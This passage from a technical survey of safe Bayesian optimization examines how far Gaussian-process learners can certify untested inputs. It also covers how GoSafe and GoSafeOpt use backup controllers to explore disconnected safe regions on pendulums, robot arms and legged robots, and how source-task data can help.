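For δ = 0.002, the numerator in the theorem is 10 × 0.002/0.01 = 2 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.004) = 0.998. The bound is then very close to Φ(2), the level the learner needs when √β = 2. According to Li and colleagues, the covariance falls below 0.002 at a distance of 4.485 length scales, which is 0.563 in the units of x. (Strictly, δ = 0.002 gives a ratio of 2.004, slightly too high. But the covariance at 4.485 length scales is about 0.00197, which brings the ratio below 2.)

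The learner therefore cannot certify any input more than 0.563 from all ten of its tests. Li and colleagues put the distance between the two safe regions at more than 0.7, so the second region is out of reach. Solving their formula for q gives a slightly smaller gap, from about −0.68 to −0.01, but at about 0.67 wide it is still wider than the 0.563 radius.

### How the radius changes with tests, noise and kernel

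The example covers ten measurements, but the learner goes on testing. For T = 0 and κ₀ = 1, setting the fraction in the theorem equal to √β and solving for δ gives

δ = √β·(v/N) / √(1 + βv/N)

When v/N is small, this is roughly √β·v/N. As N grows, the permitted covariance shrinks and the radius increases. Reducing the variance of the measurement noise by a factor of a hundred has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as much data.

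The table below gives the radius in length scales for four common kernels. The *squared-exponential* kernel, also called the Gaussian or RBF kernel, is exp(−r²/2) and describes extremely smooth functions. Matérn kernels with a lower index describe rougher functions. All the figures are calculated from the theorem with v = 0.01, √β = 2, κ₀ = 1 and T = 0.

| Kernel | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
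|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Matérn-5/2 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Matérn-1/2 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 17.7 |

The radius grows slowly with N because these kernels fall off exponentially or faster. In the worked example, however, a little growth is enough that the theorem no longer excludes a second region 0.7 away. If the length scale stays at 0.1256, the calculated radius is 0.68 at N = 60 and passes 0.7 at N = 80. The printed formula gives a gap of 0.67 instead, and for that gap the exclusion ends at N = 53.

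The length scale matters more than the number of tests. The radius is proportional to it, and learners often refit it as data arrive. If the length scale were 0.2 instead of 0.1256, the radius at N = 10 would be 0.90, and the theorem would not exclude any points just across the gap.

The size of the measurements has a smaller effect. If their root mean square is 3 instead of 1, the bound on the mean triples, which increases the radius about as much as tripling N. For the squared-exponential kernel with ten tests, the radius grows from 3.5 to 3.8 length scales. A larger √β, such as the growing one that Bottero and colleagues use, shrinks the radius. If √β were 10 after 1,000 tests, the squared-exponential radius would be 4.3 length scales instead of 4.7.

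Precise measurements weaken the theorem in Li and colleagues' synthetic benchmarks. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so v is 0.0001, and after 60 tests the Matérn-5/2 radius is 7.8 length scales. Their one-dimensional benchmark covers an interval 4 units wide and draws its length scales from between 0.1 and 1. When the length scale is above about 0.51, the radius exceeds the width of the interval, so the theorem excludes no part of it. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain why their single-task learner stayed in its first region in every run.

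### From one dataset to a whole run

The theorem applies to a single dataset. Each new test adds a point from which the learner might extend its certified set, so proving a claim about a whole run also requires induction on the number of tests.

Let g be the width of the gap, the shortest distance between the first safe region and any other. Let r_N be the radius for N tests, including the seed. Suppose all N tests so far lie in the first region and r_N is smaller than g. Every input in the other regions is then at least g away from every test, which is more than r_N. By the theorem, the learner cannot certify any of these inputs, so its next test is not in another region. If that test is safe, it lies in the first region, and the argument starts again with N + 1 tests.

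With a fixed kernel, the radius grows with N, so the experimenter has to check only the radius for the full budget. If it is smaller than g, the learner never enters another region. If the learner refits its kernel, the experimenter has to check the largest radius that any fitted kernel gives.

The induction assumes that no test lands in the gap, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A Gaussian process can wrongly certify a point as safe, and a mistaken test in the middle of the gap halves the remaining distance. On one of Li and colleagues' two-dimensional benchmarks, the single-task learner reached an average of 1.29 regions, so it sometimes crossed a gap. The benchmark functions have safe regions of various sizes scattered over the domain, and some of the gaps between them may be narrower than the radius.

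In the feedback loop, how much the theorem excludes depends on the length scale. This example divides q by 8 so that no safety value exceeds 1, and uses a squared-exponential kernel with the table's settings. With a length scale of 0.5, the radius after ten tests is 1.8, so the theorem excludes the entire second region, which is at least 2 away from any safe test. At N = 60 the radius reaches 2, and the theorem no longer excludes the nearest gains. With a length scale of 1, the radius is 3.5 after ten tests. If one of those tests was at a gain of 1, the theorem excludes only gains below about −2.5.

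### How much "cannot" means

If the theorem excludes a region, the learner provably cannot certify it. The learner may also be unable to reach regions that the theorem does not exclude, because the proof greatly overestimates how much the learner can infer from its measurements. It counts every measurement as separate evidence, although nearby measurements provide mostly the same information.

An extreme case shows how loose the bound is. Suppose all ten tests are at the same input, each returns 1, and the prior variance is 1. The exact posterior mean at a point with covariance δ to that input is 10δ/10.01, or about δ. The theorem's upper bound is Nδ/v = 1,000δ. Li and colleagues note that the regions their models explore in practice are smaller than the bound allows.

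For the Matérn-1/2 kernel, one can calculate the exact reach in one dimension. The functions it describes have the *Markov property*: if the learner knew the exact value at its outermost test, tests further back would add nothing to its prediction beyond that point. Suppose the predicted value at the outermost test is 1, with T = 0, κ₀ = 1 and √β = 2. At a new input whose correlation with that test is a, the mean is a and the standard deviation is at least √(1 − a²). Certification therefore requires

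a ≥ 2√(1 − a²)

which means that a is at least 0.894. That corresponds to a distance of only 0.11 length scales, however many tests the learner has made. The theorem's radius for a million tests is 17.7. Near the edge of a gap, the predicted value falls towards the threshold and the reach shrinks further. At a predicted value of 0.5, it is 0.03 length scales.

#### Unlimited data and the choice of kernel

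The kernel also determines whether the variance at an input with no tests nearby can shrink to zero as the number of tests grows without limit. Geostatisticians, who also use Gaussian processes, have studied this question. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (Vazquez and Bect, 2009) defines a *no-empty-ball property*, which a kernel has if the variance at an input can shrink to zero only when there are tests arbitrarily close to that input. The paper proves that the Matérn kernels have this property and the squared-exponential kernel does not.

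Their proof for the Matérn kernels constructs a rival function, as the Lipschitz argument does. If no tests come close to x, the function space of a Matérn kernel contains a smooth bump that is nonzero at x and zero at every tested input. Subtracting a large enough multiple of this bump from q gives a function that agrees with every noise-free measurement but is unsafe at x. A bound B on the function's norm limits how large the multiple can be, much as L limits how fast the Lipschitz rival can fall.

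*Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) gives a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty. For a Matérn kernel with index ν, the variance at an input up to one unit from the nearest test is at least a constant times that distance to the power 2ν. The constant does not depend on the number of tests or the noise. For Matérn-5/2, the bound is proportional to the fifth power of the distance, so it can be very small near the data but is positive at every untested input. To be classified as safe, an input across the gap needs a predicted mean that clears the threshold by at least √β times the square root of this bound.

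The squared-exponential kernel behaves differently because its functions are *analytic*, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. A nonzero bump that vanishes on a whole interval is not analytic, so the rival function does not exist for this kernel. Karvonen and Oates prove that if the tests eventually fill some interval, however small, the variance tends to zero on every bounded part of the domain, even with noisy measurements. With two or more parameters, the tests have to fill an area or volume, not just a single line or circle.

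Given unlimited tests and a correct model, a learner with this kernel and a fixed √β could therefore cross a gap correctly. The mean beyond the gap would converge to the true safety function, and the learner would certify the second region without testing the inputs in between. If √β increases during the run, the uncertainty would also have to shrink faster than √β grows. The result for noisy data doesn't give a rate at which the uncertainty shrinks.

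Li and colleagues' theorem can be rearranged to give a minimum number of tests for a given distance, which shows how impractical this would be for a wide gap. With the table's settings, certifying an input 6 length scales from the data requires more than a million tests, and certifying one 8 length scales away requires about 1.6 trillion. For gaps of one or two length scales, the theorem gives no useful minimum.

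Crossing this way is also dangerous, because the kernel most able to certify a distant region as safe is also the most likely to do so wrongly. Karvonen and Oates plot the variance over a 4-by-4 square when all the tests lie in a 1-by-1 square in one corner. With noise-free data and a length scale of 2, the variance of the squared-exponential model stays near zero well outside that corner, whereas the variance of the Matérn models rises quickly. They consider the squared-exponential model's low variance unjustified, since few real functions are analytic, and show that refitting the length scale does not fix the problem. They recommend a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 or 5/2 as the default.

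The radius in the table reflects only how quickly the covariance falls with distance, and it is smallest for the squared-exponential kernel. The proof ignores the relationships among measurements that allow a squared-exponential model to extrapolate, so the small radius does not imply that the model extrapolates poorly.

### Models outside the theorem

Some models violate the bound's assumptions and can certify distant inputs as safe after only a few tests. Li and colleagues mention the cosine kernel, cos(|x − x′|), which is stationary but does not decay with distance. Like the periodic kernels in the previous section, it gives inputs one full period apart a correlation of 1.

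The theorem also does not cover polynomial models. In the feedback loop, suppose the engineer knows that q is a quadratic function of the gain but does not know its coefficients. Three tests at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 determine the quadratic, and with perfect measurements they give q(−2) = 3. With noisy measurements, extrapolating to −2 multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by about 78. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a prediction of 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.78. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the prediction, is then about 1.4, so the learner can certify −2. If the noise is ten times as large, the lower bound is about −12.6 and the learner cannot certify −2. The learner also predicts that gains near 0 are unsafe, so it can locate the gap without testing there. All of this fails if q is not quadratic.

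An informative prior mean has a similar effect. If the prior mean is a function m(x), the posterior mean becomes

μ(x) = m(x) + c(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹(z − m)

where the last m stands for the prior means at the tested inputs. Suppose a simulator predicts a safety value of 3 at the gain −2, and the engineer trusts this prediction to within a standard deviation of 1. The lower bound at −2 is then 3 − 2 = 1, and the learner can certify it before running any test.

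Papers on safe exploration usually set the prior mean to zero and describe this as no real restriction, as Bottero and colleagues do. One can subtract a known m(x) from the data and model the remainder with a zero mean, but the threshold for the remainder is then T − m(x), which varies over the domain. In the example it is −3 at the gain −2, so the condition in Corollary 4.3 fails there even if it holds everywhere else. The safety of a test there depends entirely on whether the simulator is right about a region with no data.

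### Comparison with the Lipschitz limit

The Lipschitz argument rules out crossing a gap of any width, however many tests the learner makes. The Gaussian process theorem rules it out only for gaps wider than a radius that grows with the data, but it does not require a Lipschitz constant. If L is set too small, the learner can wrongly certify points in the gap as safe and leave its region. A wrong kernel does not invalidate Li and colleagues' bound, though a length scale that is too long makes the radius larger.

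The segment proof needs a convex domain but does not depend on distance. The Gaussian process theorem holds in a domain of any shape because it depends only on the straight-line distance to the data. In the U-shaped domain with two tips close together, it therefore does not rule out any points near the second tip.

Removing L makes it harder to say how much of the domain the learner will explore. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* notes that an earlier approach without L gave up its exploration guarantee. Bottero and colleagues recovered an exploration guarantee, but only for the reachable set. In related work on learning control policies, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts its guarantee to one connected component of the safe policies. It requires each policy to be safe by a margin. Reducing that margin can close some narrow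 gaps between regions, but only where the policies in the gap are already safe and fall short only of the required margin.

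## GoSafe and GoSafeOpt: testing unknown controllers with a backup ready

The limits described so far concern what a learner can infer about an input before testing it. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt avoid these limits by letting the learner test a controller it cannot yet certify, as long as a *backup controller* can take over before anything goes wrong. The backup must be known to keep the system safe from its current state. Both methods apply to robots and other controlled systems, where a trial takes time and a computer can monitor it. If the trial finishes without switching to the backup, the learner has watched the new controller run safely and can certify it, however far it is from all those tested earlier.

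This permission avoids the rival-function argument against SafeOpt, in which any test outside the first region could be a failure, because the backup can end such a test before it fails.

### Safety over the course of a trial

SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event. The experimenter chooses the controller's parameters a and gets back a reward and a safety value. Baumann and colleagues also model what happens during the trial. The *state* s of a system is everything that determines how it will move next, such as its angles and velocities. A margin function q̄(s) measures how far a state is from violating the constraint, for example by the distance to a wall. The safety value of a controller is the smallest margin during the trial:

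q(a, s₀) = min over t of q̄(s(t))

Here s₀ is the state in which the trial starts, and the threshold is 0.

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt assume that the system is *Markovian*, which means that its motion from a given state depends only on that state and the controller. A controller that is safe from state s can therefore serve as a backup whenever the system is in s, even if a different controller brought it there.

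The feedback loop from the earlier sections shows how much time a backup has. The loop's polynomial corresponds to the equation of motion

y″ + (k² − 1)y′ + y = 0

where y is a displacement and k is the gain. Suppose that each trial lasts ten seconds and starts at rest with a displacement of 1, and that the displacement must stay between −3 and 3. With a gain of 2, it falls steadily towards 0. With a gain of 0, it swings to the other side and passes −3 after about 2.3 seconds.

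If the computer switches from gain 0 to gain 2 after 2.0 seconds, the displacement peaks at a magnitude of 2.6 and the trial stays safe. If it waits until 2.2 seconds, the displacement at the switch is still only 2.6, but it is changing so fast that it overshoots to 3.2. Safe switching therefore requires knowing from which states the backup still works, as well as monitoring the constraint.

### The joint safe set

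GoSafe stores this knowledge in a *joint safe set* of pairs (a, s). A pair belongs to the set if the learner can certify that controller a is safe when started from state s. The learner can use the set to look up which controllers are certified for a fixed starting state and which backups are available from a given state during a trial.

The learner extends the joint set with the same kind of Lipschitz certificate as SafeOpt, but with one constant for controllers, L_a, and another for states, L_s. It places a grid over the states so that every real state is within a distance h of a grid state. From a certified pair (a, s) with lower bound ℓ(a, s), it certifies a new pair (a′, s′) if

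ℓ(a, s) − L_a·|a − a′| − L_s·(|s − s′| + h) ≥ 0

The extra h covers the real states that lie between grid points.

Two safe regions that are separate for one starting state may be connected in the joint set. In the loop, a ten-second trial that starts from a displacement of 1 is unsafe for gains between about −0.88 and 0.88. (Gains just below 1 are unstable, but the displacement does not have time to reach 3.) If the trial starts from a displacement of 0.01, every gain from −3 to 3 is safe. Even at gain 0, where the displacement grows fastest, it reaches only about 1.7 in ten seconds.

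The learner can use this to go around the gap. It first lowers the starting displacement from 1 to 0.01 while keeping the gain at 2, then changes the gain from 2 to −2 in small steps, and finally raises the starting displacement back to 1. Each certificate still covers a whole segment, as the SafeOpt proof requires, but the segments now run through a larger space in which the two regions are connected. The experimenter must be able to place the system in a chosen starting state, which is easy for a displacement but harder for, say, a robot in mid-stride.

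### GoSafe's three stages

Before each trial, GoSafe runs through three stages in order and carries out the first one that still has something to offer:

1. **SafeOpt step.** With the normal starting state fixed, the learner tests a certified controller that might be the best one or might allow it to certify others.
2. **Joint expansion.** The learner tests a certified pair of controller and starting state that might enlarge the joint set. It is not looking for a better controller here, only for more backups and more states from which they work.
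3. **Global search.** The learner picks the most uncertain controller outside the certified set, starts it from a state that has a backup, and monitors the trial.

Joint expansion comes before the global search because it supplies the backups for that search. According to Baumann and colleagues, a learner that skipped this step would know so few safe states that it would have to interrupt many of its trials.

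During the global search, the computer checks whether the system has reached the *border* of the known safe states. A grid state is on the border if it has at least one certified controller but lies within 2h of a state with none. As soon as the system reaches the border, the computer switches to a controller certified from that state, and the learner adds the interrupted pair to a list of stopped trials. If the system never reaches the border, the learner adds the new pair to the joint set and returns to the first stage to explore around it.

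An interrupted controller may have been safe, since the system had only reached the border of the known safe states. Whenever the set of known safe states grows, the learner rechecks its list of interrupted trials. If the state where it stopped a trial is no longer on the border, it removes that trial from the list and may run it again.

### What GoSafe guarantees

The safety theorem requires SafeOpt's assumptions and a correct Lipschitz constant for the states. If these hold, the constraint is satisfied at every moment of every trial with probability at least 1 − δ.

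This follows from the SafeOpt theorem for the first two stages, because the learner tests only certified pairs in them. The proof for the global search has three steps.

- The state changes continuously, so the system cannot leave the set of known safe states without passing through the border.
- Until then, every state it visits has a certified controller. That controller's safety value is the smallest margin from now on, which includes the margin at this moment, so the current state satisfies the constraint.
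- At the border, the computer switches to a controller certified from the current state. Because the system is Markovian, the certificate holds regardless of how it got there.

To describe how far GoSafe can get, Baumann and colleagues enlarge SafeOpt's reachability operator. Suppose the learner knows q up to an error of ε on a set S of pairs. The first two stages can then certify

J_ε(S) = S together with every (a′, s′) for which some (a, s) in S satisfies q(a, s) − ε − L_a·|a − a′| − L_s·(|s − s′| + h) ≥ 0

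With several constraints, the inequality must hold for each of them. The global search adds further pairs:

G_ε(S) = J_ε(S) together with every (a, s) such that S contains a backup for s, and the trajectory from s under a never touches the border of J_ε(S)

Applying G_ε repeatedly to the seed S₀ gives the largest set that GoSafe can learn, Ḡ_ε(S₀). By the second theorem, GoSafe finds a controller within ε of the best one in this set, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike J_ε, the operator G_ε contains no term for the distance between controllers. A gap of any width can therefore separate a new controller from the certified ones, as long as the system's motion stays among familiar states.

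GoSafe is therefore guaranteed to find the global optimum, the best safe controller, only if that controller's trajectory from the normal starting state never touches the border of Ḡ_ε(S₀). The best controller may well fail this condition, for instance if it reaches its target quickly by passing through states that no certified controller can handle. GoSafe would interrupt it every time, even though it would have been safe if left alone.

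### The pendulum experiment

On the Furuta pendulum described earlier, Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune the two feedback gains between 0 and 1, one for the angle of the pole and one for the angle of the rotating arm. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of zero.

The first stage ran for 20 iterations and the joint expansion for 100, and then the global search began. The computer stopped most of the global trials early and switched to a backup controller to keep the pole balanced. The global search found the second safe area, and SafeOpt steps inside it led to the slightly better controller. The pole never fell in several runs of the whole algorithm.

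For comparison, they used *expected improvement with constraints*, a standard method that favours inputs likely to beat the best result so far and discourages, but does not rule out, those likely to violate a constraint. It found a similar optimum in 28 iterations with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 iterations with 7 failures in another. GoSafe had used 120 iterations before its global search began.

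The two methods used different kernels, so this comparison does not isolate how many extra trials safety requires. GoSafe's length scale for the gains was 0.01, a hundredth of their range, so each test gave information only about gains very close to the ones tested. Baumann and colleagues gave the other method a length scale of 0.1 to let it explore faster, which accounts for part of its lead in speed.

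The experiment also departed from the theory in several ways. The researchers held β constant at 3, ended the joint expansion after a fixed number of trials, and searched globally only from the normal starting state. The computer measured the state 50 times per second, far below the 1,000 typical in robotics. It therefore switched to the backup before the system reached the border, as soon as the lower bound on the safety margin fell below 1. For comparison, an upright pole is π/2 radians, or about 1.57, from its limit.

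After each stopped trial, they also entered 0 into the model for both the reward and the safety value, in place of measurements of what the controller would have done. These zeros lower the predictions for similar controllers, which could hide part of a safe area next to a stopped trial, though the length scale is so short that the effect does not reach far.

### GoSafeOpt: backups from past trials

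Joint expansion is the most computationally demanding part of GoSafe. A grid with ten values per coordinate has a thousand states in three dimensions and a million in six, and the learner has to combine each state with every candidate controller. According to Sukhija and colleagues, GoSafe is hard to use when the state has more than three dimensions. Their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, skips the joint expansion and collects backups from trials that it runs anyway.

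This works because of the Markov property. Suppose controller a runs safely from the normal start and passes through state s. The run from s onwards is also safe, so a is a valid backup for s, and its smallest margin from s onwards is at least as large as for the whole trial. A single trial therefore provides a backup for every recorded state. In the robot-arm experiments, Sukhija and colleagues typically added 50 to 100 recorded states from each trial.

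GoSafeOpt alternates between local exploration, which is SafeOpt plus the recording of states, and global exploration, in which it starts the most uncertain uncertified controller. During a global trial, the computer compares each measured state s with the recorded pairs (b, r), where r is a state that controller b once passed through safely. It lets the trial continue only if some pair satisfies

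ℓ(b) ≥ L_s·(|s − r| + Ξ)

for every constraint. Here ℓ(b) is the lower bound on the safety value of b from the normal start, and Ξ is the farthest that the state can move between two measurements. Otherwise, the computer switches to the recorded controller with the largest remaining margin.

The rule keeps just enough safety margin for one more measurement interval. If the inequality holds, the safety value of b from the current state is at least ℓ(b) − L_s·|s − r|, which is at least L_s·Ξ. The system moves by at most Ξ before the next measurement, so this value falls by at most L_s·Ξ and stays nonnegative. If the inequality then fails, b can still take over safely.

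In the feedback loop, suppose the learner has recorded only the states from a trial at gain 2. The displacement never exceeded 1 in that trial, so the smallest margin was 2. The constant L_s = 1 is valid for this backup because the sum of the squared displacement and squared velocity never increases at a stable gain. With Ξ = 0.1, the learner stops a trial and switches to the backup once the state is more than 1.9 from every recorded state. At gain 0, this happens after about 1.3 seconds, and the displacement then peaks at 0.7. Switching at 2.0 seconds would still have been safe, so the rule is cautious.

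At gain −2, the loop moves exactly as it does at gain 2. Every state it passes through is already recorded, so the learner never switches to the backup controller and certifies −2 after a single trial. It can then explore the second region with ordinary SafeOpt steps.

#### Its guarantees

Like GoSafe, GoSafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds throughout every trial. If the state measurements are noisy, the learner can add a bound on the noise to Ξ. It then stops trials sooner, and the guaranteed probability is somewhat lower.

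Its optimality theorem requires the best safe controller to be *discoverable*, meaning that local exploration can reach it from controllers the learner has certified at some point in the run. This condition holds if one uncertified controller in the optimum's region stays close to recorded states throughout its trial and local exploration leads from there to the optimum. It can hold even if the computer would interrupt the optimum itself if the learner tried it first.

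Sukhija and colleagues argue that this condition often holds in practice because good controllers tend to visit states similar to those visited by other safe controllers. This argument is in some tension with the reason for crossing a gap, which is to find controllers that behave differently. The more differently a controller behaves, the more likely the computer is to interrupt it. In the loop, gain −2 passes easily but offers nothing new. The method is most useful when controllers with very different parameters move the system through similar states, but some do so faster or more accurately.

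The theorem guarantees success after a finite number of trials, but that number may be large. A later version by Widmer and colleagues, described below, gives a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the number of candidate controllers.

### Results on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on three tasks with a seven-joint Franka arm, two in simulation and one on the real robot. They compared it with SafeOpt on the reaching task and with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for more parameters, on the other two.

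| Task | State dimensions | Tuned parameters | Runs × trials | Safe trials, GoSafeOpt | Safe trials, SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position (simulated) | 6 | 2 | 20 × 200 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Following a path (simulated) | 7 | 4 | 20 × 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Following a path (real arm) | 6 | 3 | 3 × 50 | 100% | 100% |

In the reaching task, GoSafeOpt entered the disconnected region that SafeOpt had missed. It found a controller that scored within 0.007 of the best controller from the grid search, well inside the required accuracy of 0.1.

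The 99.9% corresponds to roughly 4 unsafe trials out of 4,000. All happened during local exploration, when the learner was testing controllers it had already certified, and none during the uncertified trials with a backup. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt would have failed similarly if it had started in the second region. A larger β would have prevented the failures but slowed exploration.

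In the simulated path-following task, the arm had to move along a curve as fast as possible without straying too far from it. GoSafeOpt again found considerably better controllers than SafeOptSwarm. Expected improvement with constraints found controllers about as good as GoSafeOpt's, but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

The real arm had to follow a path next to a wall. The three parameters scaled the controller's stiffness along each axis relative to the manufacturer's setting. The seed was 0.6 on each axis, and the allowed range was 0 to 1.2. The computer received the state 250 times per second and checked the switching rule 100 times per second. In one global trial, the arm headed for the wall and the backup steered it away.

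GoSafeOpt chose 1.2 on both axes along the path, which tracked the path more accurately than the manufacturer's setting of 1.0. Since 1.2 is the upper limit of the range, an even stiffer controller might have done better. SafeOptSwarm found worse controllers in the same 50 trials, but a gap between safe regions may not be the reason. Uncertified trials can also save time within a single region by testing controllers that local exploration would have reached eventually.

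These experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm. Instead of waiting for local exploration to finish, the learner switched to global exploration after a set number of trials, at most 30 in the reaching task, 100 in the simulated path-following task and 20 on the real arm. The rule for switching to the backup controller compared the current state with only a subset of the recorded states, using distance limits that the researchers chose with the simulator's help. They report that safety still holds for suitable limits, but that the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find the optimum.

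Sukhija and colleagues tested different ways of dividing trials between the local and global stages on a one-parameter toy system with two safe regions. The learner started in the region without the optimum. It progressed faster with five local trials per round than with ten, because it reached the better region sooner. With only one local trial and ten global trials per round, it got stuck at a poor controller because it had recorded too few backups for the global trials to succeed.

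### Later uses

In the most demanding use so far, Widmer, Kang and colleagues tuned six feedback gains on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose state has 24 dimensions (*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2023). The constraint required the joints to stay close to their planned angles and speeds throughout the trial. They also gave the model five numbers describing the gait, such as stride length, so that data from the trot could help them tune the crawl later.

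In ten simulated runs per method, neither GoSafeOpt nor SafeOpt violated the constraint, and GoSafeOpt found better gains than SafeOpt. GP-UCB, which ignores safety, scored only slightly higher than GoSafeOpt on the trot, and violated the constraint in 4.7% of its trot trials and 8% of its crawl trials. On the real robot, GoSafeOpt found good gains for both gaits within 50 trials, without violating the constraint in any of three runs. With the tuned gains, the robot recovered from pushes and stayed upright with socks on its feet, but it tended to fall with the original gains.

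Widmer and colleagues do not show that the robot's safe gains form separate regions. As with the real arm, GoSafeOpt may outperform SafeOpt partly by jumping ahead within one region.

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware. They list the pendulum and the four-legged robot among the applications of safe Bayesian optimization. Like Fiedler and colleagues, they note that a constant β, such as the 3 in the pendulum experiment, often invalidates the theoretical guarantee. Wischnewski and colleagues, whom they cite, reported safety violations caused by badly chosen Gaussian process settings. Backups carry the same risk because their safety margins come from the same kind of model.

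Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for choosing actions from rewards, use similar interruptions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes two algorithms, SAILR and SOOPER, that treat a trial as over once the backup policy takes control. It criticizes safe Bayesian optimization for typically ignoring the Markov structure of such problems and for handling only a few parameters. GoSafeOpt does use the Markov structure, but the second criticism still applies. The experiments above tuned two to six parameters, and Sukhija and colleagues deliberately did not address very large numbers of parameters.

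### When an interruption keeps a trial safe

#### Frequent and complete measurements

Each trial starts in a recorded state, where the distance in GoSafeOpt's switching rule is zero, so it can begin only if ℓ(b) ≥ L_s·Ξ for some backup b. If the measurements are too far apart in time, Ξ is so large that the computer stops every uncertified trial immediately. A fast robot therefore needs frequent measurements. Widmer and colleagues give 500 to 1,000 per second as typical for four-legged robots.

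Setting Ξ too low is more dangerous, because the switch may then come too late. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating Ξ from a simulator or from careful experiments, for example with the seed controller. The seed may be a poor guide, however, because a controller that barely moves the robot doesn't show how far the robot could travel in a hundredth of a second under an aggressive controller. The constant L_s poses the same problem.

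The measurements must also cover everything that affects the system's future behavior. Suppose a motor loses torque as it heats up, and the computer does not measure the motor's temperature. A backup that worked from one position when the motor was cold may then fail from the same position when it is hot. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen settings for the backup model can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it.

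#### Repeatable trials

Both algorithms certify a new controller after one uninterrupted trial. This is sound if the system is deterministic, as the proofs assume, because the same start then always leads to the same trajectory. If wind or ground conditions vary between trials, a controller may succeed by luck in its first trial and fail in its second, which would run without a backup because the controller is already certified.

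#### A backup that acts in time

Some systems pass a point of no return long before they violate the constraint. In the loop, that point came about 0.2 seconds before the displacement reached its limit. For a car on ice, it may come several seconds before the crash. The switching rule handles this correctly if its constants are right, because it depends on whether the backup would succeed, not on how close the system is to violating the constraint. But if the backup works from only a few states, the computer will interrupt nearly every new controller, and the learner will stay in its first region.

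Each interruption must also be harmless. Switching a running robot to a different controller can jolt it, and if a process has to restart from the beginning after every interruption, each trial may take a day.

#### Harm that depends on the current state

Sukhija and colleagues exclude constraints on a total that builds up over a trial, such as the heat a component absorbs or the radiation a patient receives. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and the uncertified controller adds 6 before the switch and the backup adds 6 after it. The trial exceeds the limit even though each controller stayed below it.

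An engineer can sometimes fix this by adding the running total to the state. The margin is then the unused part of the limit, which depends only on the current state. The computer must switch to the backup while enough of the limit remains for the backup to finish. The extra coordinate also makes it harder to find a recorded state close to the current one.

#### Harm that takes time to develop

The method cannot help when the damage is complete before anyone can respond. In the spinal stimulation example used to introduce SafeOpt, a painful pattern hurts the patient before the physician can switch it off. Similarly, a mixture of chemicals may explode before any valve can close.

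A single drug dose fails for a different reason. Its effects may take hours to appear, so there is plenty of time to watch, but after the injection there is no controller left to replace. An antidote could serve as a backup only if doctors already knew it would work from whatever condition the patient had reached. A slow infusion is more like a robot trial because a nurse can stop it when the first symptoms appear. But the drug already in the blood keeps acting, so the nurse has to stop the infusion while the patient can still tolerate the remaining effect.

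## Transfer from a related task: using source data to certify distant regions

When a test can cause damage too quickly for a backup controller to prevent it, the learner needs evidence about the far side of the gap before it tests there. Li and colleagues take this evidence from a *source task*, a related system for which data already exist. The *target task* is the system that the learner is exploring. The source data might be an engine manufacturer's measurements from an earlier prototype, or results from a simulator in which a robotics team can test unsafe settings freely.

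If the source task is clearly safe in a distant region and the target task closely resembles it, the target is probably safe there too. The learner can then certify inputs in that region without first testing nearby inputs on the target task.

### One model for both tasks

The learner fits a single Gaussian process to the safety functions of both tasks. It labels each measurement with its task, and the kernel gives the covariance between any two labelled inputs, including a source input and a target input.

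Suppose there are M source measurements z_s with noise variance v_s, and N target measurements z with noise variance v. Write K_ss for the covariances among the source inputs, K_tt for those among the target inputs and K_st for those between the two groups. The joint table, with a semicolon between its two rows of blocks, is

Ω = [ K_ss + v_s I, K_st ; K_stᵀ, K_tt + vI ]

For a new target input x, let w(x) be the column of its covariances with all M + N measurements. The posterior mean and variance are

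μ(x) = w(x)ᵀ Ω⁻¹ (z_s, z)

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − w(x)ᵀ Ω⁻¹ w(x)

These are the single-task formulas with the source data added, and the certification rule stays the same. In the joint model, an input far from all the target tests can still have a high covariance with a nearby source measurement. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem on Gaussian process confidence then rules out only inputs far from both the source and the target data.

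They illustrate this with the one-dimensional function from their single-task example, whose second safe region the learner could not reach. The source function has the term sin(x²) where the target has x²/3. At x = 0.5, in the second region, the source value is 0.72 and the target value is 0.55. With source data from that region, the joint model certifies part of it as safe without target tests there.

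### How strong the correlation must be

A case with one source measurement shows how much the two tasks must have in common. Suppose both safety functions have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and their values at the same input have correlation ρ. The learner knows from a noise-free measurement that the source value at a distant input is s, and it has no target data nearby. The target value at that input then has

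mean ρs and variance 1 − ρ²

With T = 0 and √β = 2, the learner certifies the input when

ρs ≥ 2√(1 − ρ²)

The table gives the smallest source value that satisfies this condition for a positive ρ. The last column is the probability that a source value drawn from the prior is at least that large.

| Correlation ρ | Smallest source value s | Probability under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.285 | 39% |
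| 0.9 | 0.97 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 0.03% |

A source value drawn from the prior is above the safety threshold half the time. The learner can use most of these safe source values to certify target inputs if the correlation between source and target is 0.99, but almost none if it is 0.5.

More source data does not remove this limit. In this model, once the learner knows the source value at x exactly, source measurements at other inputs add no information about the target at x. The variance stays at 1 − ρ² until the learner tests the target near x.

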